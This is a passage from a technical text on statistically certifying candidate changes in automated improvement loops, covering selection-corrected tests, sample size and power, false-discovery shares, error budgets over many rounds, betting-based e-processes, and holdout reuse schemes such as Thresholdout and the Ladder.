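The noise also makes the expected length finite. *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) shows that with normal noise of standard deviation τ, the conditional interval is always less than √(1 + SE²/τ²) times as long as the ordinary interval. With a standard error of 2 points, the limit is about 1.41 times the ordinary length when τ is 2 points and 2.24 times when τ is 1 point.

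Adding noise makes the choice worse on average. If the true gains of 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points around zero, the winner's average true gain is 2.6 points without added noise and 2.2 points with τ = 2. Ranking on half of the tasks would also give 2.2 points, because halving the tasks doubles the error variance, as adding the noise does.

Data fission splits each measurement, rather than the set of tasks, into two parts. For a normal measured gain D with a known standard error, the loop draws noise ω with the same standard deviation and forms D + ω and D − ω. Their covariance is the variance of D minus the variance of ω, which is zero, so the two parts are independent. The loop can rank candidates by the first part and certify the winner with the ordinary bound on the second. Each part has a standard error of 2.83 points, the same as a measurement on half of the tasks.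 Data thinning applies the same idea to other distributions, such as those of counts.

For independent right-or-wrong tasks, fission and thinning offer little over an ordinary random split, and fission also requires a known standard error. They are more useful when the data cannot be split into separate observations, for instance when only a total is available. Like splitting, they leave the first part out of the certificate. Liu and Panigrahi (2025), in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps*, explain that carving can therefore improve both the choice and the power of the test.

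### Softmax selection with a regret budget

The noise level determines how much selection quality the loop gives up. Bakshi and colleagues offer a way to set it in advance. Their method chooses candidate k with probability proportional to

exp(D(k)/(τσ)),

where σ is essentially the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains and τ is a temperature, as in SIREN's weights. This rule is called a softmax, or exponential mechanism. As τ approaches zero, the best-measured candidate almost always wins.

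Regret is the best measured gain minus the chosen candidate's measured gain. The average regret, in units of σ, is at most τ × ln K for K candidates. The user sets a regret budget q, and the method uses τ = q/ln K to keep the average regret within qσ. For 20 candidates and q = 1, τ is 0.33. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, a candidate that leads another by 1 point is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen. If only two candidates are serious contenders, with measured gains of 6 and 5 points, the method picks the first 82% of the time, and the average regret is 0.18 points, far below the budget of 2 points.

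Regret compares measured gains rather than true ones, so it penalizes the loop for passing over a candidate that scored well by chance. The loss in true gain is usually smaller.

The conditional distribution follows from a general rule, stated for example in *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026). The density of a measurement after selection is its density before selection, multiplied by the probability of selection given that measurement and rescaled so that the total is 1. For ordinary ranking, the probability is 0 below the runner-up and 1 above it, which gives the truncated normal distribution. For the softmax, it rises smoothly, and the formula that makes the choice also gives its value. The p-value for a true gain Δ is then

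∫_D^∞ φ(u; Δ) Λ(u) du / ∫_−∞^∞ φ(u; Δ) Λ(u) du,

where φ(u; Δ) is the normal density with mean Δ and standard deviation SE, and Λ(u) is the probability of choosing candidate k if it had measured u and the other candidates' results had stayed the same. A computer can evaluate both integrals quickly. In the race between 6 and 5 points, with the temperature treated as fixed, the p-value falls from 0.22 to 0.07.

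Bakshi and colleagues compared their method with three others in simulations that selected the top three candidates. In the first example, with 20 candidates and normally distributed data, the polyhedral intervals were 496% longer than theirs. It included a decoy with no real effect but a variance five to ten times that of the other candidates, so the decoy sometimes reached the top three by luck. When it did, the zoom correction's intervals covered the decoy's true value less than 95% of the time, while the conditional methods kept their stated coverage.

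The next table shows how much longer the polyhedral intervals were in the main simulations. The true values of the third and fourth candidates differed by 0.3 standard errors of their difference under weak separation and by 2 under strong separation.

| Data | Extra length, weak separation | Extra length, strong separation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 453% | 99% |
| Right-or-wrong outcomes | 70% | 19% |
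| Pairwise comparisons | 102% | 30% |
| Importance of model features | 254% | 134% |

The larger percentages are not very reliable measures of a typical difference. Polyhedral intervals have infinite expected length for normal data, so their average length over 500 repetitions depends heavily on the few in which the winner barely beat the runner-up, and it would not converge with more repetitions. Comparing median lengths would be more informative.

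The comparison with sample splitting doesn't have this problem. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar length or somewhat longer, and much higher regret. The softmax intervals were also no longer than those of the zoom correction, although they have the stronger, conditional guarantee. Bakshi and colleagues prove that the method remains valid in large samples for many kinds of non-normal data, including right-or-wrong outcomes.

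In an automated loop, the random draw must happen only once. If an operator repeats it until a favorite candidate comes up, the actual selection probability no longer matches the one in the formula, and the certificate is invalid.

### Selection rules without a formula

Many loops select candidates by rules that have no simple formula. For example, a loop might train a neural network on the measured gains, use cross-validation to choose its settings, and propose the candidate the network ranks first. Liu and Panigrahi handle such rules by running them repeatedly on simulated data. They keep the simulated datasets that lead to the observed choice and train a generative model on them. The model learns a transformation between the test statistic's distributions before and after selection. Reversing this transformation removes the effect of selection, so an ordinary test applies.

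In one example, cross-validation chooses the number of knots, or joining points, in a flexible curve. The example uses 2,000 generated datasets with no real relationship, in all of which cross-validation chose five knots. The estimated coefficients clearly departed from the standard normal distribution that an ordinary test assumes, but they closely matched it after the learned transformation. The error guarantee depends on how accurately the model learns the transformation.

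This approach suits a ranking model that takes only numbers as input and trains quickly. It is much harder to apply when a language model reads transcripts of failures on the certification sample to decide what to propose. Each simulated dataset would need its own realistic transcripts, and the language model would have to process every set.

### Correcting for the stability of the choice

Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, give a correction that requires only a limit on how much the choice can depend on the data, so they don't have to calculate the conditional distribution. They compare the actual choice with a guess by someone who knows the selection method and the distribution of the data, but not the data. A choice is η-stable if, for nearly all datasets, no candidate's probability of being chosen is more than e^η times its probability under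 the guess. The idea comes from differential privacy.

For any η-stable selection method, ordinary bounds are valid if their error level is αe^(−η) instead of α. The guess is independent of the data, so the bound for the guessed candidate is wrong with probability at most αe^(−η). Ignoring the rare datasets for which the limit fails, replacing the guess with the actual choice multiplies this probability by at most e^η, which brings it back to at most α. The guarantee is mainly an average one, rather than conditional on which candidate won.

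Zrnic and Jordan add noise from a Laplace distribution to make the choice of a winner stable, and the noise has to be large. With 20 candidates, η = 1 and half of the error allowance reserved for the rare datasets, its average size is 6.5 standard errors, or 12.9 points in the running example. The multiplier for a two-sided 95% interval is then 2.60, compared with 3.02 for Bonferroni. Raising η to 2 reduces the average noise to 6.5 points but increases the multiplier to 2.93. Zrnic and Jordan also cite a correction by Benjamini and colleagues that needs no noise and gives a multiplier of 2.82 here, so it would be better than adding noise with η = 2.

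Zrnic and Jordan also calculate how large a lead guarantees that the noise rarely changes the winner. For 20 candidates and η = 1, a lead of 59 standard errors guarantees that the candidate with the best measured score is chosen at least 90% of the time. In the running example, that is 119 points, more than the full 0 to 100% accuracy scale. A smaller lead could be enough, but noise of 12.9 points would make the choice among ordinary prompt edits nearly random.

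The method compares better when there are many candidates. With 500 candidates, its multiplier for η = 1 is still 2.60, while Bonferroni's is 3.89, although the average noise grows to 16.2 points. In a simulation that used 50 observations to select one of 50 to 200 features, the stable method made better selections than sample splitting, with intervals of about the same width. It can also handle data that cannot be split into independent parts, such as a time series.

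## What the corrections cost in power

Each correction makes it harder to certify a change that works, because it either raises the threshold or leaves fewer tasks for certification. Sample size provides a common measure of the lost power.

### Sample size for one test and for many

The earlier sample-size formula for a 5% level and 80% power extends to any error level a and power 1 − β. To detect a true gain of δ, a one-sided test needs

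n = (z(a) + z(β))² s²/δ²

tasks, where z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. The first term sets the threshold, and the second is the extra distance that lets a good candidate clear it reliably. A Bonferroni correction for K candidates changes only the first term, from z(0.05) to z(0.05/K).

In the running example, a single fixed candidate with a true gain of 5 points needs 396 tasks for 80% power.

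| Candidates covered | Tasks needed for 80% power | Power with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 80% |
| 5 | 643 | 57% |
| 20 | 852 | 38% |
| 100 | 1,093 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1,434 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,436 | 0.2% |

Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the pool by 50 but the required number of tasks by only 1.7, because the tail of the normal curve beyond z shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). To make the tail K times smaller, z² has to rise by about 2 ln K, and the required sample grows at nearly the same rate as z². In this example, each tenfold increase in the pool adds 330 to 350 tasks.

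The first few candidates add the most to the sample size needed to maintain power. Geneticists encountered this pattern when they began testing a million DNA variants at a time. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power*, calculated that ten two-sided tests need 70% more data than one, while ten million need only 13% more than one million.

The number of tasks needed grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, but the number of answers grows faster because every candidate has to attempt every task. Certifying the best of 20 takes 20 × 852 = 17,040 candidate answers, compared with 396 for one fixed candidate. If a loop is limited to 400 tasks, its power falls quickly as the pool grows, as the last column of the table shows.

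The same arithmetic limits how many tasks a ranking model can save by shrinking a large pool. Suppose a model could cut a million candidates to 1,000 without ever discarding the good one. The number of tasks needed would fall from 2,436 to 1,434, so a loop without the model could match its power by collecting 1.7 times as many tasks. *The paltry power of priors versus populations*, by Zhan, Arking and Bader, reached a similar conclusion for genetic studies. It found that enlarging the study was exponentially more valuable than even perfect prior knowledge of which variants were likely to matter. But its argument leaves out the effort of measuring each candidate, which is small for one more DNA variant and large for one more prompt.

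### Getting the sample size right

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* checks the two-sided version of the formula on real leaderboard results. For three pairs of models, it drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size, and the test detected the difference in 80 to 83% of them, compared with a target of 80%.

The paper also describes an easy mistake in adjusting for shared tasks. Many power calculators assume that the two systems answer separate tasks, so users may multiply the result by one minus the correlation between the systems' scores. With three of the five tools and formulas examined, this gives about half the correct number of tasks. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 instead of 1,028. Using the standard deviation of the paired differences, as in the formula above, avoids the problem.

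That standard deviation matters as much as the number of candidates. Hu and Tang found values from 0.17 to 0.45 for rewrites of an instruction. Over that range, a single fixed candidate with a 5-point gain would need about 70 to 500 tasks. A pilot run on development data can estimate the standard deviation before the loop sets a sample size.

Related tasks can cost far more than the correction for selection. For groups of related tasks, *Resolution Diagnostics* multiplies the sample size by

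1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average group size and ICC is the correlation between paired differences within a group. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models on one MMLU-Pro leaderboard differ by 6.6 points, much of it from particular subjects. Grouping the questions by subject raises the required number from 432 to 13,621. This calculation treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects. A team that cares only about this fixed mix of subjects does not need the increase, but a team that expects an edit to help with new subjects does.

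### Whole procedures on 400 tasks

How often a loop succeeds depends on both its power and how often it picks the right candidate. Suppose one of the 20 candidates in the running example has a true gain of 5 points and the other 19 have none. The loop succeeds if it picks the good candidate and certifies it. The errors are normal and, at first, independent.

Splitting the tasks in half leaves 200 for choosing, which gives each measured gain a standard error of 2.83 points. The good candidate then ranks first 48% of the time. Certification on the other 200 tasks requires a measured gain of at least 4.65 points, and the good candidate passes 55% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.48 × 0.55, or 26%. Using 40% or 60% of the tasks for choosing lowers the rate to about 25%.

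Bonferroni uses all 400 tasks for both steps. The good candidate ranks first 72% of the time, but it must also measure above 5.61 points. It does both 37% of the time.

A ranking model trained on other data leaves all 400 tasks for a single test, which has 80% power. If the model puts the good candidate first with probability q, the success rate is 0.80 × q. This is higher than Bonferroni's success rate when q is above about 47%, and higher than splitting's when q is above about 33%. Choosing at random would give a q of 5%.

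The next table adds a second case, where the candidates share their tasks and the incumbent's answers, so their errors have a correlation of one half.

| Procedure | Success, independent errors | Success, correlation ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on 200 tasks, certify on 200 | 26% | 40% |
| Truncated-normal test on all 400 | 33% | 63% |
| Bonferroni on all 400 | 37% | 38% |
| Simultaneous bound from the joint distribution | 38% | 44% |
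| Outside ranking that is right half the time | 40% | 40% |
| Outside ranking that is always right | 80% | 80% |

Luck that all the candidates share doesn't affect their ranking, so with only 200 tasks the good candidate now ranks first 72% of the time instead of 48%. Among the methods that keep a fixed threshold, splitting gains the most and slightly overtakes Bonferroni. A loop with one stock of 400 tasks is in this second situation, so Bonferroni's large advantage in the first column does not apply to it.

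The truncated-normal test does well in the second column because the example has one good candidate and no close second. If another candidate also had a 5-point gain and the errors were independent, the test would certify one of the two only 35% of the time, compared with 61% for Bonferroni. There is little reason to use the truncated-normal test in a loop where several near-equal improvements are expected.

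With independent errors, no fixed threshold can do much better than Bonferroni, because the union bound is then almost exact. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* finds a related limit for intervals centered on the winner's measured value. It simulates the narrowest such interval with the right coverage, which can be calculated only if the true values are known. When the winner is chosen with added noise, even this interval is wider on average than one from data fission, because it has to make up for a center that is too high.

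The comparison so far assumes that tasks are scarce. If new tasks are plentiful and the main expense is running the models, splitting can beat Bonferroni. Bonferroni on 400 tasks per candidate takes 8,000 answers. A loop could use the same number of answers to rank the 20 candidates on 360 tasks each and certify the winner on 800 new ones. With independent errors, this succeeds about 66% of the time, compared with 37% for Bonferroni. Splitting does worse in the table mainly because it leaves only 200 tasks for certification, and testing one finalist on more tasks adds relatively few answers.

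Using an outside ranking model takes even fewer answers, at 400 candidate answers, but the earlier results from Meta and from Darzi and colleagues suggest that being right 47% of the time is hard. Producing a shortlist is easier for the model. If it shortlists five candidates and Bonferroni corrects for those five, the loop beats Bonferroni over all 20 when the shortlist contains the good candidate more than about 66% of the time.

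### The share of certified changes that are bad

A 5% error level does not mean that 5% of certified changes are useless. That share also depends on how many of the tested candidates are good. If a proportion p of them have a real gain and the rest have none, the expected share is approximately

(1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p × power].

Suppose a loop tests 1,000 changes, 100 of them good, with 55% power and a 5% significance level. It certifies 55 good changes and 45 useless ones, so 45% of its certified changes are useless. If 500 were good, the same test would certify 275 good changes and 25 useless ones, and about 8% would be useless.

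The formula treats every bad change as neutral. Harmful changes pass less often than neutral ones, so the share of bad changes among those that pass is lower when many of the bad changes are harmful. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives the same formula for product experiments. In its example, 30% of changes work and power is about 85%, so about 12% of the shipped changes have no effect.

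Data from real experiments suggest that good changes are often the minority. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) studied 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimated that about 70% of the true effects were zero, and that 18 to 25% of the results significant at the two-sided 5% level were false, rising to 28 to 37% at the 10% level. They attribute these rates mostly to the number of useless changes rather than to low power. The formula supports this, since about 10% of the significant results would still be false with 70% useless changes and perfect power.

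Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, put the risk that a statistically significant improvement is false at 22% for a typical organization where about 10% of ideas succeed. That figure fits a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, because a useless change has a 2.5% chance of appearing to be an improvement. A one-sided 5% test with the same power would give 36%. In simulations where 80% of changes are useless, *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) finds that up to half of one-sided discoveries are false without a correction. It suggests interpreting this false share as the proportion of implementation spending that a company wastes.

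Selecting the best of 20 candidates raises the share of certified changes that are useless, unless the loop corrects for the selection. Suppose half of all batches contain one 5-point gain among 20 candidates, the other half contain none, and all errors are independent. With an uncorrected test on the winner, 56% of certified changes would be useless, compared with 23% with splitting and 18% with Bonferroni. Both corrections keep the rate of false certification at or below 5% per batch, but the useless share of certified changes is higher than that because many batches end without a certificate.

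A loop can lower the share of certified changes that are bad by demanding stronger evidence or by testing better candidates. In the example with 10% good changes and 55% power, requiring each change to pass a second test on new tasks would cut the bad share from 45% to 7%, but only 30% of the good changes would pass both tests. A ranking model that raises the proportion of good candidates from 10% to 50% cuts the bad share to 8% without making any good change harder to certify. A ranking model can therefore make certificates more trustworthy even if it does little to improve power.

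How strict to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues for controlling the chance of any false positive when each one has a specific and serious consequence, instead of being one small loss among many successes. In the running example, suppose 10% of candidates have a 5-point gain and the rest have none. If adopting a useless change is as bad as missing a good one, the best threshold for a single candidate is a measured gain of 4.3 points. If it is ten times as bad, the best threshold is 6.1 points, which is stricter than Bonferroni for 20 candidates.

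### Three things a decision maker may want to know

Corrections also affect how well a loop chooses and how accurately it reports the winner's value. Berman and colleagues show that these goals conflict. They distinguish three quantities:

- the estimate's error as a measure of the selected candidate's true value;
- its error as a measure of the best candidate's true value;
- regret, which is the best candidate's true value minus the selected candidate's.

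The regret here is the difference in true value between the best available candidate and the selected one, whereas the regret in Bakshi and colleagues' softmax method compares measured values. Suppose the loop selects a candidate that measures 6 points but is really worth 2, while the best available candidate is worth 5. The estimate of 6 is 4 points too high for the selected candidate and 1 point too high for the best one. The difference between these errors, 3 points, always equals the regret. Unless the regret is zero, no single number can be right for both candidates. In this example, subtracting 4 points would correct the estimate for the selected candidate but make it 3 points too low for the best one.

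Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants in total. The true difference between treatments ranged from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes, and they repeated each setting 20,000 times. They compared about ten methods on average regret, and on bias, mean squared error and coverage for each of the two values. They also simulated an online testing platform, using Berman and Van den Bulte's data to set the distribution of effects. There, they split 5,700 visitors among two to ten treatments, and 82% of the treatments had no effect.

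The table gives the methods they recommend for three of the goals.

| True difference | Least bias for the selected candidate | Best coverage for the selected candidate | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | All equal |
| 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations | Cross-fitting | Hybrid method | No correction |
| 0.8 standard deviations | No correction | No correction | No correction |
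| Simulated platform | Cross-fitting | Empirical likelihood | No correction |

Cross-fitting splits the data in half, chooses a candidate on each half, estimates its effect on the other half, and averages the two estimates. This removes most of the bias, but the two halves may yield different candidates, and then the average describes neither. The intervals can also have too little coverage in small samples. Cross-fitting is therefore better suited to forecasting than to certification.

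The paper's own method, empirical likelihood, builds an interval directly from the data without assuming normal outcomes. It uses a stricter cutoff when the leading treatments are too close to separate. It had nearly the right coverage in all the simulations. The proof assumes the differences between treatments stay fixed as the sample grows, so it does not rule out poor coverage at some small difference for a given sample size.

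No method is best for every goal, because reducing bias usually adds variance. The tradeoff can be worthwhile when two treatments are nearly equal, but when one is clearly better, a correction mostly adds noise. Mean squared error includes both bias and variance, so the methods with the lowest error are often not those with the least bias. On the simulated platform, a Bayesian estimate that pulls every result toward the average had the lowest error when there were few treatments. With more treatments, bootstrap corrections, which estimate the bias by resampling the data, had the lowest error.

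The extra variance is a particular problem for certification because, as Berman and colleagues point out, it can prevent a team from showing that a new version beats a well-tested existing one. A corrected estimate can therefore be more accurate on average but less useful for deciding whether to replace the existing version.

### The case for adopting without a correction

Regret depends only on which candidate the loop chooses. Lowering the winner's estimate afterward does not affect it, while choosing on half of the data makes it worse. For two candidates whose true values differ by g, Berman and colleagues give the expected regret as

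g × Φ(−g/SE₂),

where SE₂ is the standard error of the measured difference between them. Halving the data used for the choice multiplies SE₂ by √2. If two candidates in the running example differ by 5 points and have independent errors, the expected regret is 0.19 points when the loop chooses on all 400 tasks and 0.53 points when it chooses on 200.

Requiring a certificate can greatly reduce the expected improvement. Suppose only one of 20 candidates improves the true score, by 5 points, and the measurement errors are independent. Always adopting the best-measured candidate then improves the true score by 3.6 points on average. Requiring that candidate to pass Bonferroni reduces the average improvement to 1.9 points, and splitting the tasks between selection and certification reduces it to 1.3. If useless changes do no harm, take no money or effort to adopt and are easy to reverse, a team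 that cares only about the expected score does better without the certificate.

This argument is weaker when there is an incumbent. Berman and colleagues' regret results apply to choosing among treatments with no default, so they do not show that the best of a new batch should replace a version that already works well. The candidate with the best measured score can look better than the incumbent and still be worse, as in the earlier example where the average rewrite lowered the score by 2 points. A loop meant to minimize regret should therefore account for how rarely rewrites help, even if it does not need to control an error rate.

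Suppose that each adoption also brings review, retraining or added complexity equivalent to losing c points. If every batch contains one 5-point gain, always adopting the leader beats Bonferroni as long as c is below about 2.9 points. If only one batch in ten contains such a gain and the rest contain nothing useful, the limit falls to about 0.2 points, because most adoptions then bring no benefit.

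A team can also use all the data to choose a change, which keeps regret low, and adopt it if a mistake would do little harm. It can then measure the gain again on new tasks before claiming an improvement.

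## Certifying changes round after round

After a loop adopts a certified change, that change becomes the incumbent, and the loop bases its next proposals on it. Suppose every round uses a fresh sample and a 5% test, and no candidate in 50 rounds has a real gain. The chance of finishing without a false certification is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the loop makes 2.5 false certifications on average.

A false certification also affects later rounds. If the loop adopts a change that lowers the score by 2 points, later candidates are compared with a weaker incumbent. A candidate that only undoes the damage has a true gain of 2 points, so its certificate is correct. A log can therefore contain many correct certificates even though the system is no better than when it started.

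### An error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues limit the probability that a run contains any false certification. They named their framework, the Statistical Gödel Machine, after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their version requires a certificate instead of a proof.

Number the tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, including those that fail. Let Gₖ be everything known just before the sample for test k exists, including the candidate and the incumbent. Let Hₖ be the event that this candidate has no real gain, and Aₖ the event that the loop adopts it. The loop sets the test's error level αₖ using only Gₖ. The theorem has two conditions:

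- whenever Hₖ holds, P(Aₖ | Gₖ) ≤ αₖ;
- in every possible run, the levels α₁ + α₂ + … add up to at most δ.

The probability of any false certification is then at most δ, however long the run lasts.

To prove this, note that Gₖ determines whether Hₖ holds, even though nobody in the loop knows the answer. Averaging the first condition over all possible histories gives

P(Hₖ and Aₖ) = E[1{Hₖ} × P(Aₖ | Gₖ)] ≤ E[αₖ],

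where 1{Hₖ} is 1 if the candidate has no real gain and 0 otherwise. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false certification is at most the sum of these terms over k. That sum is at most E[α₁ + α₂ + …], which is at most δ.

The proof does not require the rounds to be independent, so each proposal may depend on everything that happened before it. It does require a test that is valid given the past, which a fresh sample provides. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) contains the same argument. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they are combining established tools, and High Confidence Policy Improvement already had a version for repeated updates.

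If the scoring method and the task distribution stay the same, and the system changes only through certified updates, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true score never falls. The theorem does not guarantee improvement, since a loop that rejects every update also satisfies it.

One suitable set of levels is αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighboring terms cancel and the infinite sum of the levels is δ. The table shows the levels for δ = 0.05 and the corresponding requirements in the running example.

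| Test | Error level | Measured gain needed on 400 tasks (points) | Power for a 5-point gain | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.9 | 71% | 500 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 4.8 | 54% | 670 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 6.6 | 21% | 1,110 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 8.8 | 3% | 1,770 |

Halving the level each time, with αₖ = δ/2ᵏ, also works but soon becomes much stricter. The fortieth test would require a measured gain of 14.9 points, compared with 8.0 under the first schedule.

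If the operator can fix a maximum number of tests, K, in advance, each test can use level δ/K. The next table shows how many certificates to expect if every candidate would raise accuracy by 5 points, although no accuracy score could rise by that much so many times.

| Number of tests | Expected certificates, levels δ/[k(k+1)] | Expected certificates, equal levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
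| 100 | 9.3 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 82 |

An open-ended schedule therefore costs a lot of power in long runs, and a team that can name a limit should do so.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a natural choice, δ/(2k log²(k+1)), adds up to 1.69δ over all rounds rather than δ. A loop with a stated error budget of 5% would therefore allocate 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with about 3.39 corrects the total.

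A loop can also recover the level of any test that passes, as in sequential graphical testing. It starts with a pool of 0.05, subtracts each test's level beforehand and adds it back if the candidate passes. Before the first false certification, every useless candidate fails, so its level never returns to the pool. The levels used on useless candidates, up to and including the first one that passes, therefore add up to at most 0.05, which gives the same bound on the error probability. After nine straight passes, the tenth test could still have a level of 0.025 instead of 0.00045.

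### Betting on the candidate

The tests described so far require a sample size chosen in advance. With an e-process, a loop can check the evidence after every task and stop at any time.

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets on the candidate before each task. As before, dᵢ is +1 for a win by the candidate, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current bankroll, with λ between 0 and 1. After n tasks, the bankroll is

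Eₙ = (1 + λd₁)(1 + λd₂) … (1 + λdₙ).

If the candidate has no real gain, the average of each new dᵢ is zero or negative, whatever happened on earlier tasks. Each factor then averages at most 1, and so does the bankroll. A large bankroll is therefore evidence of a real gain.

Ville's inequality turns this into an error bound. If there is no gain, the probability that the bankroll ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α dollars or after N tasks, whichever comes first. No stopping rule can turn a fair or unfavorable game into a favorable one, so the bankroll when the gambler stops averages at most 1. It is at least 1/α whenever the gambler reaches the target, so the probability of reaching the target, multiplied by 1/α, is also at most 1. The bound doesn't depend on N, so it also holds for an unlimited number of tasks.

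The bankroll must reach 20 to certify a change at the 5% level. With λ = 0.25, each win multiplies it by 1.25 and each loss by 0.75. The 40–24 split from the first section gives 1.25⁴⁰ × 0.75²⁴ = 7.5, too little to certify the change, even though the exact test gave a p-value of 0.030. With 64 disagreements in 400 tasks, the candidate would need 42 wins and 22 losses.

This stricter requirement lets the loop continue after an inconclusive result. If wins and losses kept the same 40–24 ratio, the bankroll would reach 20 after about 590 tasks. A loop that reran the ordinary 5% test after every task would eventually certify any change with zero gain.

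E-processes fit easily into an error budget. The loop certifies candidate k when its bankroll reaches 1/αₖ, which is 40 for the first test, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. At the same 40–24 ratio, reaching these thresholds would take about 730, 950 and 1,520 tasks, respectively.

The loop can choose λ from earlier data but not from the task it is about to bet on. The test remains valid if λ is poorly chosen, but it may miss small gains. With λ = 0.25, the bankroll grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 56% of the disagreements. If the two versions disagree on 16% of tasks, that requires a gain of about 2 points, and a candidate with a smaller real gain may never pass. To reduce this risk, the loop can divide the starting dollar among several values of λ and add up the resulting bankrolls. Picking the most successful λ afterward would invalidate the test.

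*PACE* (2026) uses a betting test of this kind for one candidate at a time, without a correction across rounds.

### Reusing one sample

Fresh tasks for every round can be expensive, so many loops reuse the same ones. The theorem's first condition then fails, because the history Gₖ contains results from the sample that the next test will use. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied this problem for holdout sets, the data researchers set aside to check their models.

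One remedy is to limit how much the answers from the sample can reveal. If the earlier answers together fit into b bits, they can lead to at most 2ᵇ different next tests. If each test would be wrong with probability at most β on fresh data, the one the loop runs is wrong with probability at most 2ᵇβ. This generalizes the earlier count of 1,023 possible prompts in ten pass-or-fail rounds.

Answers that are nearly always the same reveal much less. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in SparseValidate, a method for answering yes-or-no questions about the holdout set. Suppose a loop reports only pass or fail and replaces the sample after the first pass. Until then, the prompt generator has received only failures, so with a fixed random seed only one prompt is possible per round. The table shows the Bonferroni threshold for all the prompts that could arise while one sample is in use.

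| When the loop replaces the sample | Threshold for 10 rounds (points) | Threshold for 100 rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| After the second pass | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Never | 7.8 | 23.5 |

A loop can therefore reuse a sample through a long series of failures with a moderate statistical penalty, as long as it hides the scores and draws a new sample after each success.

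Dwork and colleagues also offer Thresholdout, which allows numerical answers. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set. The analyst learns only that the two are close or, if they differ, receives a value with random noise added. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much any single data point can affect the answers. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

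Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the published score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Participants therefore can't use small lucky fluctuations to guide their next submissions.

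The proof again counts possible histories. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, the published score can improve only about 20 times. A list of when the improvements happened and the scores published is enough to describe a whole history. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to every submission that these histories could produce. The resulting error grows like (log k/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test cases, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √k. No method can do better than about (log k/n)^(1/2).

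Blum and Hardt also attacked both kinds of leaderboard with submissions meant to inflate the score. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder had only a small bias. The two produced very similar rankings on submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where there was little overfitting.

The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to certify small changes. For 100 submissions and 400 tasks, even the best margin guarantees the leading score only to within about 45 points with 95% confidence. Sharing the leaderboard among several participants makes the guarantee even weaker. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant controls M accounts, the data needed is roughly proportional to M. The same would apply to M copies of a loop that share their results.

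In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) start from a similar method, which rounds the test results and applies a Bonferroni correction for the modifications a developer could propose. They find it too strict when most modifications are beneficial or highly correlated, and introduce corrections that account for the correlation.

The loop can also reuse data by freezing the candidate and then drawing tasks at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool, as described earlier. Wu and colleagues prove that this is valid using two facts. Given the history, each task in the pool has a fixed paired difference, even if the loop has never computed it, and the new draws are independent of that history.

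The certificate applies only to the pool's score. If a candidate has memorized the answers to 20 tasks that the incumbent fails in a pool of 400, it truly gains 5 points on that pool but may gain nothing elsewhere. When scoring is deterministic and takes little compute, running both versions on the whole pool gives this gain exactly, without a statistical test.

### Experiments with Statistical Gödel Machines

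In the current version of their paper, Wu and colleagues test the error budget in settings where the true gains are known. In the first setting, a program estimates the integrals of 36 functions and can change how finely it divides each interval. Its score is the share of integrals it estimates to within a given tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. Three policies first screened each candidate on eight paired tasks. One adopted any candidate that did better in screening, while the other two then required a betting test on up to 1,024 more pairs. A fourth policy rejected every candidate without screening it. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.001.

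| Policy | Runs with a false certification | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

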